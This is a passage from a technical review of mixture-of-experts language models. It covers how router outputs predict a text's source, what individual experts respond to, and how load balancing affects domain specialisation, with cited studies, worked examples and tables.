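Routing therefore contains information about a passage's role that its vocabulary lacks. It is less clear whether the same is true for sources. Word counts are at a disadvantage in predicting roles because a sentence has few words, and planning and reflection share much of their vocabulary. GPT-5.5 also had the whole solution as input when it assigned the labels, which gave any method that uses context an advantage over a word count. A long document from arXiv or GitHub contains hundreds of words that indicate its source, leaving little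 for routing to add.

Wang, Fayyaz and Peng also trained a probe on selected experts alone, using the fraction of each segment's tokens that went to each expert in four layers. It scored 0.701 on new solutions from the same dataset but 0.561 when it was trained and tested on different subjects, such as mathematics and code. One likely reason is that the subject also affects routing, so the pattern that marks reflection in mathematics differs somewhat in code.

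### Full gating outputs as fingerprints

The most direct case of identifying a data source from the full gating output uses physics simulations instead of text. Wang, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Mixture-of-Experts Operator Transformer for Large-Scale PDE Pre-Training*, trained a model on six collections of simulations, including fluid flows and spreading chemical reactions, to predict the next frame from the previous ones. Each expert layer selects 4 of its 16 routed experts.

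For each collection, the researchers averaged the softmax output of one layer over many simulations to get a profile *Y*. They assigned a new simulation with the gating output *I* to the collection with the smallest cross-entropy,

−(*I*₁ log *Y*₁ + … + *I*₁₆ log *Y*₁₆).

This amounts to the earlier Bayes calculation, with gating values in place of counts and all sources assumed equally likely beforehand. It predicted the source correctly 97.7% of the time in the second layer.

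This method can use the scores of experts that do not run. For example, suppose a layer selects two of four experts, and a new input has the gating output (0.50, 0.30, 0.15, 0.05). Source A has the profile (0.45, 0.30, 0.15, 0.10), and source B has (0.45, 0.30, 0.05, 0.20). The cross-entropy is 1.16 for A and 1.29 for B, so the method chooses A. The two profiles differ only in experts 3 and 4, which this input does not activate.

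Physics data have a problem similar to that of vocabulary in text. The collections record different numbers of physical quantities, and the researchers filled the missing ones with a constant so that all inputs had the same shape. That filler could identify some collections without any physics. It probably doesn't explain all of the results, because two of the collections contain the same fluid equation at different viscosities. The method recognised 2% of the simulations from one of these two after 50 passes through the training data, and all of them after 250. The model's hidden states changed over the same period, so the improvement may not come from the router's own weights.

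For text, the oldest widely known method of this kind is an embedding, a list of numbers that should be similar for texts with similar meanings. In *Your Mixture-of-Experts LLM Is Secretly an Embedding Model for Free*, Li and Zhou (2024) joined the full gating outputs for a text's last token from every layer into one list, which has 1,024 numbers for OLMoE and 1,792 for DeepSeekMoE. They compared this list with the usual alternative, the last token's hidden state in the final layer. The comparison used the Massive Text Embedding Benchmark, where higher scores are better, and involved no further training.

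| Model | Embedding | Classification | Clustering | Sentence similarity | Average of six task types |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeekMoE-16B | Hidden state | 44.8 | 25.9 | 34.5 | 35.4 |
| | Routing | 44.1 | 17.5 | 41.1 | 35.9 |
| Qwen1.5-MoE | Hidden state | 46.4 | 24.3 | 28.4 | 35.2 |
| | Routing | 39.0 | 10.6 | 24.0 | 29.5 |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | Hidden state | 44.2 | 23.8 | 35.4 | 36.3 |
| | Routing | 43.5 | 17.7 | 44.7 | 38.1 |

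Classification and clustering are the tasks closest to source prediction, and routing scored lower than the hidden state on both in all three models. Routing scored higher on sentence similarity in two of the models. It can score higher because the hidden state came from one layer while the routing came from all of them, and because cosine similarity uses only part of the information in the vectors it compares.

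Li and Zhou then put each text into a prompt that asks for its meaning in one word. With this prompt, OLMoE's average score rose to 53.7 for hidden states but only to 42.4 for routing, and the gap between the two in classification widened in every model. Adding the similarity scores from the two embeddings gave a better average than either embedding alone in all three models, with or without the prompt. For OLMoE with the prompt, the combined average was 55.2.

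The prompt also removes one way vocabulary can affect the result, because every text now ends with the same token and differences in the gating output at that position can come only from the text before it. On the sentence-similarity tests with DeepSeekMoE, the last token's routing scored 61.2, while the average over all tokens scored 46.0. The averaged profile used in most studies of sources is therefore a poor summary of meaning, but it may still identify a source well because it preserves the effects of word frequencies.

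### Unfamiliar text and false answers

Other researchers use routing to detect text unlike what the model usually processes, without identifying its source. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick took 16 sequences of web text and either shuffled or reversed their tokens. They measured the router's confidence as the highest value in the full gating output, averaged over tokens, and found that it was lower for the scrambled versions. They argue that training aligns the router with the main directions of ordinary hidden states, and that scrambled text produces hidden states that fit those directions less well, which makes the gating scores more even.

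Shuffling leaves every word count unchanged, so this drop in confidence cannot come from vocabulary. Shuffling would also work well in a test of source prediction. However, 16 sequences from one collection are too few to show how large the effect is in general.

Entropy is another measure of how evenly the router spreads its scores. For a gating output *p*, it is −(*p*₁ log *p*₁ + … + *p*_E log *p*_E), which is highest when all experts score the same. In *Variational Routing*, Li and Wicker (2026) trained IBM's Granite model further on OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, and used the entropy at the last token to tell these questions apart from those in four other sets.

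The reported measure, the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), is the chance that a random unfamiliar question gets a higher score than a random familiar one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The standard router averaged 0.652, ranging from 0.612 for easy science questions to 0.683 for law. Two modified routers, which treat the routing scores or the selection of experts as uncertain and need additional training, reached about 0.75.

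Entropy is a weak signal partly because it ignores which experts the router favours. The gating outputs (0.50, 0.30, 0.15, 0.05) and (0.05, 0.15, 0.30, 0.50) have the same entropy but favour different experts. A classifier that received all the values could tell them apart. The modest scores of entropy detectors are therefore weak evidence of how well the full gating output could identify a source.

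*Mixture-of-Expert Blocks Contain Strong Hallucination Detection Signals* (Fonseca, Rodrigues and Romano, 2026) uses routing to detect false statements in a model's answers. It combines six measures based on the experts with scores derived from hidden states and attention, and trains small classifiers on answers labelled by another model. For whole answers, the best classifier reached an average AUROC of 0.88 with OLMoE and 0.91 with Google's Gemma 4. For single tokens, the best averages were 0.76 and 0.75.

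Routing was only part of the input, and a detector that uses no routing scored nearly as well, with 0.85 and 0.90 for whole answers. No routing measure worked well alone on both models. These results show that routing can help in a mixed detector, but they are weak evidence that routing by itself reveals whether an answer is true.

### The missing comparison of full scores with selected experts

No one appears to have compared how well the full gating output and the top-k selection predict a text's source, using the same texts, layers and classifier. Wang, Xin and colleagues state that the full softmax output contains meaningful information beyond the four experts that run, but they did not repeat their classification with only those four.

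Wang, Fayyaz and Peng's probe on full logits from nine layers scored 0.731 for whole segments, and their probe on selection fractions from four layers scored 0.701. The probes also used different collections of solutions, so the 0.03 gap could come from the type of routing signal, the number of layers or the solutions.

Fonseca and colleagues found that measures based on selected experts did better than one based on the full gating output. The entropy of the full output had an AUROC of 0.57 for whole answers in OLMoE and 0.33 in Gemma 4, where a value below 0.5 means the signal ran opposite to the expected direction. The effective number of experts, which is one divided by the sum of their squared shares of use, had an AUROC of 0.69 in OLMoE and 0.78 in Gemma 4.

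That comparison is not matched either, because the entropy describes one token at a time while the usage measures accumulate over the answer. The scores also depend on how a measure is averaged over layers and tokens, which can produce differences of 0.09. Gini impurity, another of the measures, is one minus the same sum of squares that the effective number of experts uses, so the two must rank answers identically for any one layer and token. Yet for OLMoE, Gini impurity scored 0.60 and the effective number of experts scored 0.69.

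A proper test would be cheap, because a single pass of a text through a model produces all the records at once. OLMoE would suit it, since its training data are public. One would take several thousand documents from sources such as arXiv, GitHub, Wikipedia and general web pages, cut them into passages of equal length, and build these features for each passage:

- how often each expert ran, which gives 1,024 numbers;
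- the average mixing weight of each expert, counting zero when it did not run, also 1,024 numbers;
- the average full gating output, again 1,024 numbers;
- word counts;
- the average hidden state in each layer.

Each set of features would go to the same type of classifier. The three routing records have the same length, so none would have an advantage from size. Selection frequencies and average gating outputs could also be combined, because each can separate texts that the other cannot. Documents from one website or code repository should all go in either the training set or the test set. Otherwise the classifier could learn features specific to one site or repository and appear to recognise a whole source.

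Passage length matters as much as the choice of features. With passages of 500 tokens, every method might reach 99% accuracy, and we could not tell which is better. Differences would be easier to detect with passages of 8, 16 or 32 tokens and small training sets.

Two controls would account for differences in vocabulary between sources. The first subtracts the average routing record for each token type, taken across all sources, from the record of every token of that type. If the router responded only to the current token, the remainder would average zero in every source. Attention also mixes information about neighbouring words into the hidden state, so the first control does not remove every effect of vocabulary. The second control therefore adds routing to a classifier that already has the word counts and measures the improvement.

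If the full gating output then predicted the source better than the selected experts did, the scores of experts that never run would contain extra information about the source. There is some reason to expect only a small gain, since next-token prediction does little to shape those scores. If the two did equally well on short passages, a researcher with only a list of selected experts would lose little by not having the full output. Neither result would show what any single expert does. Researchers have studied that by looking at the tokens individual experts process, and the next section covers their findings, including how well routing predicts a word's part of speech.

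## What individual experts respond to: words, features or tasks

Researchers have variously described a single expert as responding to particular words or parts of speech, the meaning of a word in its context, narrow tasks such as closing a bracket, or bundles of unrelated features. These descriptions conflict less than they seem to, because the studies examined different models, layers and samples of each expert's tokens.

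### Words and parts of speech

The idea that experts respond to words comes largely from OpenMoE, a family of early open models in which routing depended mostly on the token itself. The token "ed" went to the same few experts whether it ended "preferred" or "led". OpenMoE's developers listed the tokens that each expert in one layer processed most often and found similar words together. One expert's list included "can", "will" and "would", and another's included "have", "has" and "had".

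Expert 21 in that layer processed slightly more code than most of its neighbours because the router sent it a few symbols especially often. Its most frequent tokens included the equals sign and the line break, which are more common in code and mathematics than in ordinary prose. Someone who counted only the sources of its tokens might have called it a code expert.

These assignments settled early in training and hardly changed, even when the developers cut the share of code in the training data from 52% to 20% and switched to a different training objective. The developers' explanation is that sending a familiar token to an expert that has never processed it would raise the prediction error, so training pushes the token back to its usual expert.

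Lasy and colleagues measured how far the word alone determines routing in two newer models. They counted which experts each token type usually activated, then used the counts to predict the selected experts on other text. Their measure, F1, combines precision (the share of predicted selections that are correct) with recall (the share of actual selections that were predicted):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

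Predicting that every expert always runs would score about 0.22 in both models. The word counts scored 0.56 in layer 11 of OLMoE and 0.30 in layer 12 of gpt-oss-20b, and adding the previous token raised these scores to 0.63 and 0.36. The current word therefore explains much of the routing in layer 11 of OLMoE and rather little in layer 12 of gpt-oss-20b. In layer 4 of gpt-oss-20b the word counts scored 0.47, which fits the idea that early layers depend more on the token itself.

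Routing may also depend on grammar. Jiang and colleagues noticed that Mixtral often sent all the pieces of a word, such as "self" in Python or "Question" in English, to the same expert, and took this as a sign that routing follows syntax more than topic. Antoine, Béchet and Langlais (2024), in *Part-Of-Speech Sensitivity of Routers in Mixture of Experts Models*, tested this in six models with 5,000 English sentences, about 116,000 tokens. They labelled each token with the part of speech of the word it belonged to.

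In each layer, the experts that processed the most tokens of each part of speech were identified, with as many experts chosen as the model selects per token. Averaged over layers and parts of speech, these experts did 39% to 52% of the work, compared with 7% to 25% if the tokens had been spread evenly. The concentration was greatest for punctuation, where two of the 16 experts in one layer of Phi-3.5-MoE did 85% of the work.

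An expert that receives many tokens of every kind would also raise these figures, so Antoine and colleagues compared each expert's mix of parts of speech with the mix in the whole corpus. The mixes differed in every model, but least in DBRX and Mixtral, which have only 16 and 8 experts per layer.

They then trained a small network to predict a token's part of speech from the list of experts that processed it in every layer. It was correct for 75% of tokens with OLMoE and 89% with Phi-3.5-MoE, with the other four models in between. Simply choosing each word form's most common part of speech was correct 91% of the time. Nuriyev and Kulp's decoder showed that routing contains a good deal of information about the word, and the word usually determines the part of speech. The data were also split by token, so the same word could appear in both the training and test sets. The network may therefore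 have learned to recognise words without learning anything about grammar. A better test would use only words such as "record" that can be a noun or a verb.

The scores may also understate how much information the routing contains. The network's input had one entry per selected expert and layer, which suggests that it received expert numbers as quantities. The numbers are only arbitrary labels, so expert 5 is no more like expert 6 than like expert 60. The three models with 8 or 16 experts per layer scored 84% to 89%, and the three with 60 or 64 scored 75% to 82%. This difference would fit the explanation that arbitrary labels are harder to use when there are more of them.

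### Words in context

If routing depended only on the word, the same word would activate the same experts in every context. The test with the word "apple" showed that this holds roughly for the first layer of gpt-oss-20b but not for later ones. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick attribute OpenMoE's context-independent routing to insufficient training. That is probably not the full explanation, because OpenMoE's developers found the same pattern in DeepSeekMoE, which another company trained. They did not find it in Mixtral, and suggested this was because Mixtral was likely built from a dense model.

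*Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts* (2026) gives a similar example from a specially built model with 1,024 experts in each of eight layers. The sets of experts activated by "bank" in "muddy river bank" and in "The central bank" had a Jaccard similarity of only 14% in each of the first two steps of the comparison and 33% in the third. These values match two sets of four experts that share one expert and two experts, respectively. Two random sets of four out of 1,024 would almost never overlap, so the word still affects routing alongside the context.

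Comparing one word in two sentences gives only weak evidence. *Probing Semantic Routing in Large Mixture-of-Expert Models* (Olson et al., 2025) reports larger tests in six models. One test uses Word-in-Context, a dataset of sentence pairs that share a word, which has the same sense in some pairs and different senses in others. If routing depended only on the word, the selected experts would overlap equally in both kinds of pair. Another test uses SWORDS, a collection of sentences with possible substitutes for one word, to keep the sentence fixed while replacing the word with a close substitute or a poor one.

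The researchers corrected the overlaps for chance, which matters when comparing models because two random selections share, on average, a quarter of their experts in a model like Mixtral and an eighth in one like OLMoE. Experts overlapped more when the word had the same sense and when the substitute was close in meaning. The effect was strongest in the middle layers.

Sentences that use a word in the same sense probably also share more of their other words, so those shared words, rather than the sense, may explain the first test's result. The substitution test avoids this problem, but close substitutes tend to have similar hidden states before the model processes any context. The prompts also asked for the word's definition, and the effect may be weaker in ordinary text. Still, the two tests together are good evidence that both the word and its context influence which experts run. Because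 the tests compare whole sets of experts, they don't show what any one expert does.

### Narrow tasks

Herbst and colleagues tried to describe experts one at a time. They conclude that most carry out narrow tasks rather than specialising in a domain or detecting particular words. Their best-known example is expert 17 in OLMoE's last layer, which closes LaTeX brackets.

They first looked for the text on which each expert has the largest effect. They scored each token by the length of the vector that the expert adds to the hidden state, which is the expert's mixing weight times the length of its output. For each expert, they took the 20 passages containing the highest scores. They also applied the logit lens, which multiplies the expert's output by the matrix that normally turns the final hidden state into next-token scores, and recorded the three tokens that the output favoured most. Google's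 Gemini 3 Flash then used the passages and tokens to write a one-sentence label for each expert.

The researchers did this for every expert in eight layers of OLMoE and three layers each of ERNIE-4.5-21B and Qwen3-30B-A3B. They sorted the labels into four roles:

| Role | Example | Active on | Favours as next token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of words | OLMoE, layer 1, expert 57 | "amine" in "glutamine" | Fragments that continue a rare chemical name |
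| Syntax | ERNIE, layer 15, expert 0 | "and" in "boots and the like" | "alike", "like" |
| Subject matter | OLMoE, layer 4, expert 3 | Patents and legal documents | "patents", "inventor" |
| Formatting | OLMoE, layer 15, expert 17 | LaTeX formatting commands | Closing brackets |

Some labels are even narrower. Expert 12 in layer 44 of Qwen3 is active on Iranian provinces, counties and districts. Expert 59 in layer 14 of OLMoE is active in the rules of role-playing games, where it links "DR" to "Damage Reduction". Of the examples in the table, only the patent expert resembles a domain expert in the usual sense.

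Gemini checked each expert's label by judging which of twenty passages fitted it. The expert was active on ten of them, and other experts in the same layer were active on the other ten. The F1 score was above 0.8 for most experts.

A further test used the labels of 30 OLMoE experts, ten in each of three layers, to make predictions. For each expert, Gemini wrote 20 sentences with a trigger word that should activate the expert and a target word that the expert should favour. In "We need to address the elephant in the room", the trigger is "the" and the target is "room". The researchers checked the sentences by hand, then ranked all 64 experts in the layer by how much each one's output directly raised the target word's score. In most cases the labelled expert ranked first or in the top eight. On sentences written for other experts, it was inactive 80% of the time.

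Both results need a baseline. OLMoE runs only eight experts per token, and the other 56 contribute nothing, so any selected expert that raises the target's score at all is automatically in the top eight. Ranking first is therefore much stronger evidence than ranking in the top eight. An expert that ran on a random eighth of all tokens would be absent from 87.5% of unrelated sentences, more than the 80% in the test. But the experts usually ran on the matched sentences, so the contrast between matched and unmatched sentences is still informative.

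### Scoring specialisation without labels

Herbst and colleagues also wanted a measure that did not depend on human categories or a language model's descriptions. They grouped OLMoE's vocabulary into clusters of tokens with similar output vectors, which the model uses to score each possible next token. They did this with 10, 50, 100, 1,000 and 5,000 clusters. With 10 clusters, the groups correspond to broad topics, and with 5,000, to themes as narrow as bees and honey.

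They used the Jensen–Shannon divergence to compare each expert's distribution over the clusters with the average for its layer, across a million tokens. A score near 1 means that the expert concentrates on clusters the rest of the layer ignores. They scored the tokens each expert received and the tokens its output favoured separately. To check for noise, they simulated experts that drew the same number of tokens at random.

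The scores for received tokens rose in the early layers and again in the middle ones. The scores for favoured tokens rose sharply in the last layers, where scores based on 5,000 clusters were far higher than scores based on ten. Herbst and colleagues take this as strong evidence that experts specialise in narrow tasks rather than broad domains.

A simplified example shows how much the gap between scores can establish. Suppose the layer as a whole uses four narrow clusters equally. Anatomy and diseases form one broad cluster, medicine, while contracts and patents form another, law.

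| Expert's tokens | Score with two broad clusters | Score with four narrow clusters |
|---|---|---|
| Half anatomy, half diseases | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| All anatomy | 0.31 | 0.55 |
| Half anatomy, half patents | 0 | 0.31 |

The medical expert in the top row gets the same score at both levels. The gap that Herbst and colleagues found is therefore evidence against broad domain experts in the last layers. But the score also rises for the expert that handles anatomy and patents, two unrelated themes, so the measure can't distinguish an expert with one narrow task from an expert with several unrelated ones.

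### Bundles of unrelated features

Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde argue that an expert normally has several unrelated roles. They reason that text contains far more kinds of content than a layer has experts, so each expert must process several kinds. Under what they call the domain specialisation hypothesis, the kinds that share an expert are related, so that anatomy, diseases and medical procedures go to the same one. Under their superposed specialisation hypothesis, the kinds that share an expert are largely unrelated. The name comes from superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has neurons by letting features share neurons.

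A linear router can easily produce such bundles. Suppose anatomy and patents correspond to perpendicular unit vectors *a* and *b*, and an expert's row in the router is *a* + *b*. The expert's score is 1 for a hidden state equal to *a* or *b* and 0 for one perpendicular to both, so the expert responds to either theme.

Lasy and colleagues give two reasons why training might favour this arrangement. The first is that features sharing the same neurons interfere with each other if they often occur together, but only a little if they rarely do. An expert for anatomy and patents would seldom have to process both at once.

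Their other reason for the mixing is load balancing on small batches, which spreads each kind of text over many experts. This can hardly be the main cause in OLMoE, because it used large batches and its experts are still about as mixed as those of gpt-oss-20b.

The researchers tested the hypotheses with sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a network that turns a hidden state into a long list of numbers, nearly all zero, from which it can approximately rebuild the original. Each position in the list serves as a feature. The lists had 32,768 positions for OLMoE, with 32 nonzero per token, and 131,072 for gpt-oss-20b, with 64 or 128 nonzero.

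They estimated how much each feature contributes to each expert's selection. They took the gap between the expert's logit and the logit it has to beat to be among the top *k*, and calculated how much this gap would shrink without the feature. They kept the features that helped the expert more on tokens where it ran than on tokens where it did not, and assigned each feature to at most one expert.

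They then took each expert's 20 most important features, had a language model describe each one, and sorted the descriptions into about 50 clusters by meaning. They argue that if an expert had a single coherent domain, its features should fall into one cluster. If the 20 features were a random sample from 50 equally large clusters, they would fall into 50 × (1 − 0.98²⁰) ≈ 16.6 clusters on average. The measured average was 11.3 clusters in layer 20 of gpt-oss-20b and 10.8 in layer 15 of OLMoE.

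The features of one expert are thus more alike than a random sample, but still cover many topics. Expecting a domain expert to stay within one of 50 clusters is strict, since a medical expert could reasonably cover several, but a domain that needed 11 would be hard to call coherent. Real clusters also differ in size, which lowers the number expected by chance below 16.6, so the experts may be closer to random than they appear.

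The features of one randomly chosen expert in layer 12 of gpt-oss-20b, for example, include words for injuries such as "bruised", notation in code and science, the endings of brand names, and electronic components such as diodes. Another expert was active on both instructions in C++ programs and names of herbs and spices.

The researchers also predicted routing from the features, varying how many active features per token they kept. In layer 20 of gpt-oss-20b, F1 was 0.28 with only the strongest feature and 0.79 with 128, compared with 0.37 from word counts. No single feature came close to determining which experts processed a token.

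Each neuron in an expert can respond to a single concept even if the router sends that expert unrelated kinds of token. Herbst and colleagues compared twelve models and found that one neuron in an expert was often enough to detect a concept, such as a part of speech or a LaTeX element, that took several neurons to detect in dense models. They infer that the whole expert should then have a coherent role. But an expert could have one neuron that responds only to diodes and another that responds only to bruises, and the router would still send it both kinds of token.

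*Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts* (2025) reports clean representations in artificial models with 100 features, ten dimensions and ten experts. Experts that represented more features separately from other features generally ran less often on arbitrary inputs and more often when their own features were present. Lasy and colleagues reply that this result concerns an expert's weights, whereas their hypothesis concerns the inputs the router sends to it.

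### Why two sets of scores cannot be compared

Herbst and colleagues report F1 scores mostly above 0.8, while RouterInterp, the method of Lasy and colleagues, averages 0.49 on gpt-oss-20b and 0.60 on OLMoE. This does not mean that Herbst and colleagues' method describes experts better, because the two methods were tested differently.

The proportion of positive examples alone makes a large difference to F1. Herbst and colleagues used ten positive and ten negative passages, while Lasy and colleagues used 15 positive and 85 negative. Always answering "active" gives an F1 of 0.67 on the first test and 0.26 on the second. A scorer that recognises 64% of an expert's passages and wrongly accepts 13% of the others, roughly RouterInterp's average on gpt-oss-20b, would get about 0.72 on the first and 0.54 on the second.

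Herbst and colleagues also took positive examples from the passages where the expert's output was largest, whereas Lasy and colleagues used passages containing any token routed to the expert. The scorer in the first test could accept a rough fit, while the scorer in the second had to reject cases where only the word matched.

Lasy and colleagues ran several methods in their own setting, with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna as the scorer:

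| Basis of the explanation | gpt-oss-20b | OLMoE |
|---|---|---|
| The 100 tokens seen most often with the expert | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Passages with the largest output, as in Herbst and colleagues | 0.38 | 0.31 |
| Passages with the highest router scores | 0.42 | not given |
| RouterInterp, from 45 features per expert | 0.49 | 0.60 |

In a check with 150 examples, the scorer agreed with human judges 86% of the time, and two humans agreed with each other 81% of the time, so RouterInterp's advantage is probably not a quirk of the scoring model. A score of 0.49 still leaves much of the routing unexplained, and the explanations get longer as they include more features.

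Labels based on the largest outputs were so narrow that they scored exactly zero for 19% of OLMoE's experts. This is because an average OLMoE expert processes one token in eight, and closing LaTeX brackets, for example, make up far less of ordinary text than that. Herbst and colleagues' labels describe the passages where an expert has its largest effect, while RouterInterp describes everything that activates it, so both can be true of the same expert.

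### Neurons that belong to a domain

If experts mix unrelated content, domain specialisation might exist at a finer level. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, looked for it in individual neurons in six models. They used nine groups of text covering chat, mathematics, medicine, Chinese and code. All but code came in two formats, ordinary answers and multiple-choice questions.

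For each neuron, they measured how much it adds to the hidden state over a body of text:

importance = √(sum over tokens of (*m* × *a*)²) × ‖*w*‖

Here *m* is the mixing weight of the neuron's expert, which is zero when the expert does not run, *a* is the neuron's activation, and *w* is the vector the neuron adds to the output. In each layer, they took the most important 6.25% of neurons for each group. Two separate samples from the same group shared 58% to 74% of these neurons, depending on the model, while samples from different groups shared 15% to 24%. Two random sets of neurons of this size would share about 6%.

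As with routing, different vocabularies could explain the gap. Zhou and colleagues therefore repeated the measurement using only token types that occurred in every sample of every group. In OLMoE, the overlap between different groups rose from 23.7% to 48.2%, so the words that a domain uses explain a good part of the difference between domains. The overlap within a group also rose, from 74.3% to 85.7%, and the gap shrank from 51 percentage points to 37. In the other five models, 82% to 91% of the gap remained.

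This is the most direct evidence that the same word activates different neurons in different kinds of text, and it is more systematic than the examples with "apple" and "bank". But it is based on only the six to eleven token types, depending on the model, that occurred in all the samples. These made up 9% to 16% of the text and are probably punctuation marks and very common words. The hidden state of a comma in a medical text can also reflect the medical words around it.

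Which neurons were important depended on format as well as subject. On average across models and several selection sizes, ordinary answers and multiple-choice questions from the same category shared only 35% of their important neurons, while two samples of the same format and category shared more than 60%. A neuron labelled "mathematics" may therefore be partly specific to multiple-choice mathematics. Domains still differed clearly when the researchers compared them within a single format.

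The neurons' roles also kept changing during training, long after expert-level patterns had stabilised. Between OLMoE's first and last pre-training checkpoints, the rank correlation of neuron importance was only 0.34. The important neurons differed noticeably between many neighbouring checkpoints, even though hardly any tokens had moved to other experts. So even when routing settles early, as in OpenMoE, what an expert does with its tokens can still change.

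Semantic specialisation doesn't increase steadily with training either. *Investigating Expert Semantic Specialization in Mixture-of-Expert Models*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, introduced a Semantic Specialization Index based on sparse autoencoder features. The index rose and fell during training while the models improved. The researchers suggest that there is an optimal amount of specialisation. A link between the index and model quality over one training run can't establish that, because many other things change at the same time.

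### How mixed experts can still reveal a source

Mixed experts and identifiable sources fit together because different experts mix different things. Suppose a layer has four experts and selects two per token, and text contains six kinds of token, each with its own pair of experts:

- formulas go to experts 1 and 2;
- code goes to experts 3 and 4;
- dialogue goes to experts 1 and 3;
- legal citations go to experts 2 and 4;
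- recipes go to experts 1 and 4;
- place names go to experts 2 and 3.

Every expert handles three unrelated kinds of token, so none corresponds to a single domain. Expert 1, for example, could be accurately labelled "formulas, dialogue and recipes". In each of three example sources, one kind of token makes up 60% of the text and the other five make up 8% each. The table shows the share of tokens that each expert processes.

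| Source | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 | Expert 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physics papers, mostly formulas | 76% | 76% | 24% | 24% |
| Software, mostly code | 24% | 24% | 76% | 76% |
| Novels, mostly dialogue | 76% | 24% | 76% | 24% |

Heavy use of expert 1 could mean a physics paper or a novel, and heavy use of expert 3 could mean software or a novel, so heavy use of both points to a novel. A classifier that receives the whole routing profile can use this combination even though no expert specialises in novels.

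Real experts handle many more than three kinds of token, so their use on each source is closer to the average. That would explain why the preference ratios in gpt-oss-20b cluster around 1. The small remaining differences can still add up over a long text.

Zhou and colleagues found a real counterpart to this example. They identified the neurons that were important for only one of the nine groups of text, then found the experts that contained more of a given group's neurons than expected. In OLMoE, these experts made up 17% of the total but contained 72% of the group's exclusive neurons. They received 30% of the expert selections for their own group's text and 17% of those for text from the other groups. The router therefore selected them almost twice as often for their own group, but still used them regularly for other text.

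The neurons an expert contains are positively but weakly related to what the router sends it. Across OLMoE's experts, the median correlation between having a group's neurons and being selected for that group was 0.64, but part of this comes from the measure itself, because a neuron gains importance whenever its expert runs more often. When the researchers divided out that effect, the correlation fell to 0.20 in OLMoE and ranged from 0.16 to 0.38 across the six models.

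Lasy and colleagues suggest that sets of experts, or a token's path through the layers, may be easier to interpret than single experts. A layer has far more possible sets of experts than single experts, so a set can correspond to a much narrower kind of token than any single expert in it.

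## Models trained on data whose domains are known

When researchers find no domain experts in a released model, the model may lack them, or the researchers may have compared the wrong domains. Training a model on text they have already divided into domains removes much of this doubt, because they can compare its routing with a known division. Such experiments show that experts can specialise by domain, but whether they do depends heavily on how much text the load balancing covers at once during training.

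### Eight languages as eight domains

In *MoE Routing Testbed*, Falke, Anastassacos and colleagues (2026) trained small models on equal amounts of Wikipedia text in German, Korean, Japanese, Chinese, Hebrew, Thai, Hindi and Arabic. They chose languages with different scripts so that many tokens would clearly belong to one domain. The basic model has a single layer with 32 experts and selects four per token, so each of the eight languages could have four experts to itself.

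Even in this mix, some tokens, such as digits, punctuation and names, belong to no particular language. To find them, the researchers trained a classifier to predict the language from a single token, and it was right 79% of the time. They counted a token as domain-specific if the classifier predicted its language correctly and with high confidence, and as generic otherwise. The classifier had to be built without attention. With attention, it was nearly always right, but it used neighbouring words to label generic tokens too, so it couldn't separate them from domain-specific ones.

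Falke and colleagues used these labels to build a reference router that sends each domain-specific token to the four experts reserved for its language and lets the model choose the experts for generic tokens. The model predicted worst when every token had to stay with its language's experts. It predicted best when about half did, and at that setting the reference router beat every learned router in the study. Falke and colleagues therefore treat this router as an upper bound, though it is only the best one they tried.

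### Routing purity

The testbed's main measure, routing purity, is the share of an expert's tokens that come from its most common domain, averaged over the experts:

purity = (1/*E*) × sum over experts of (tokens from the expert's most common domain / all its tokens)

Falke and colleagues compute purity from domain-specific tokens only. If one expert receives 900 Thai and 100 Hindi tokens and another receives 500 of each, the purity is (0.9 + 0.5)/2 = 0.7. With eight domains, an expert that receives equal numbers of tokens from each scores 0.125, the minimum.

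An expert that receives only one token has a purity of 1, so purity needs to be paired with a measure of how evenly the experts are used. Utilisation is the sum of the experts' shares of the tokens, with each share capped at 1/*E*, where *E* is the number of experts. Four experts with shares of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% have a utilisation of 0.25 + 0.25 + 0.20 + 0.10 = 0.8, and perfectly even use gives 1.

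A router that responded only to a token's script would have a purity close to 1, because the domain-specific tokens are the ones whose language a classifier can recognise from the token alone. High purity therefore does not show that experts specialise in subjects. The testbed gives good evidence of whether experts divide text along an obvious boundary, but weaker evidence about domains that share most of their words, such as physics and philosophy papers in English.

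### Why balancing over one text splits a domain

Suppose a layer has four experts and selects one per token, with a gating value close to 1. If a batch contains 1,000 tokens, all of them code, perfect balance requires each expert to receive 250. If the next batch contains 1,000 tokens from novels, each expert must receive 250 of those too, and so ends up with equal amounts of code and fiction.

If the penalty covers both texts at once, experts 1 and 2 can take 500 code tokens each, and experts 3 and 4 can take 500 fiction tokens each. Every expert still receives a quarter of the 2,000 tokens. The balancing penalty from the first section gives these values:

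| Arrangement | Purity | Average penalty, each text separately | Penalty, both texts together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every expert takes a quarter of each text | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Experts 1 and 2 take the code, 3 and 4 the novels | 1 | 2 | 1 |

Separate penalties push the router away from domain experts. The joint penalty is the same whether or not experts specialise by domain, so next-token prediction can determine whether they do. This agrees with the earlier proof that balancing suppresses whatever a batch's hidden states have in common.

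Training software often computes the penalty over very little text. Large training runs divide each batch among many processors, and each processor handles a few sequences at a time, called a micro-batch. Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Demons in the Detail* that most open-source training software computes the penalty within each micro-batch, which often comes from a single domain.

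Falke and colleagues tested the effect in 98 configurations. They applied balancing across 1, 2, 8, 16 or all 64 sequences of a batch, and each sequence contained a single language. They compared four balancing methods: the usual penalty, DeepSeek's biases, and two algorithms that give each expert an equal or nearly equal number of tokens.

When the penalty covered one sequence at a time, weakening it raised purity but lowered utilisation. This trade-off shrank as the penalty covered more sequences. The choice of method mattered much less, and all four methods worked well when they covered enough sequences. This supports DeepSeek's explanation that its biases and its penalty gave different results because the biases covered more text at once.

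Models that combined high purity with high utilisation also predicted the testbed's text better, with a rank correlation of −0.80 between a combined score and prediction error. To save time, some training systems limit how many tokens an expert may process at once and skip the excess. Such limits removed this advantage. Under strict limits, purity fell, and the best predictions came from strong balancing over few sequences.

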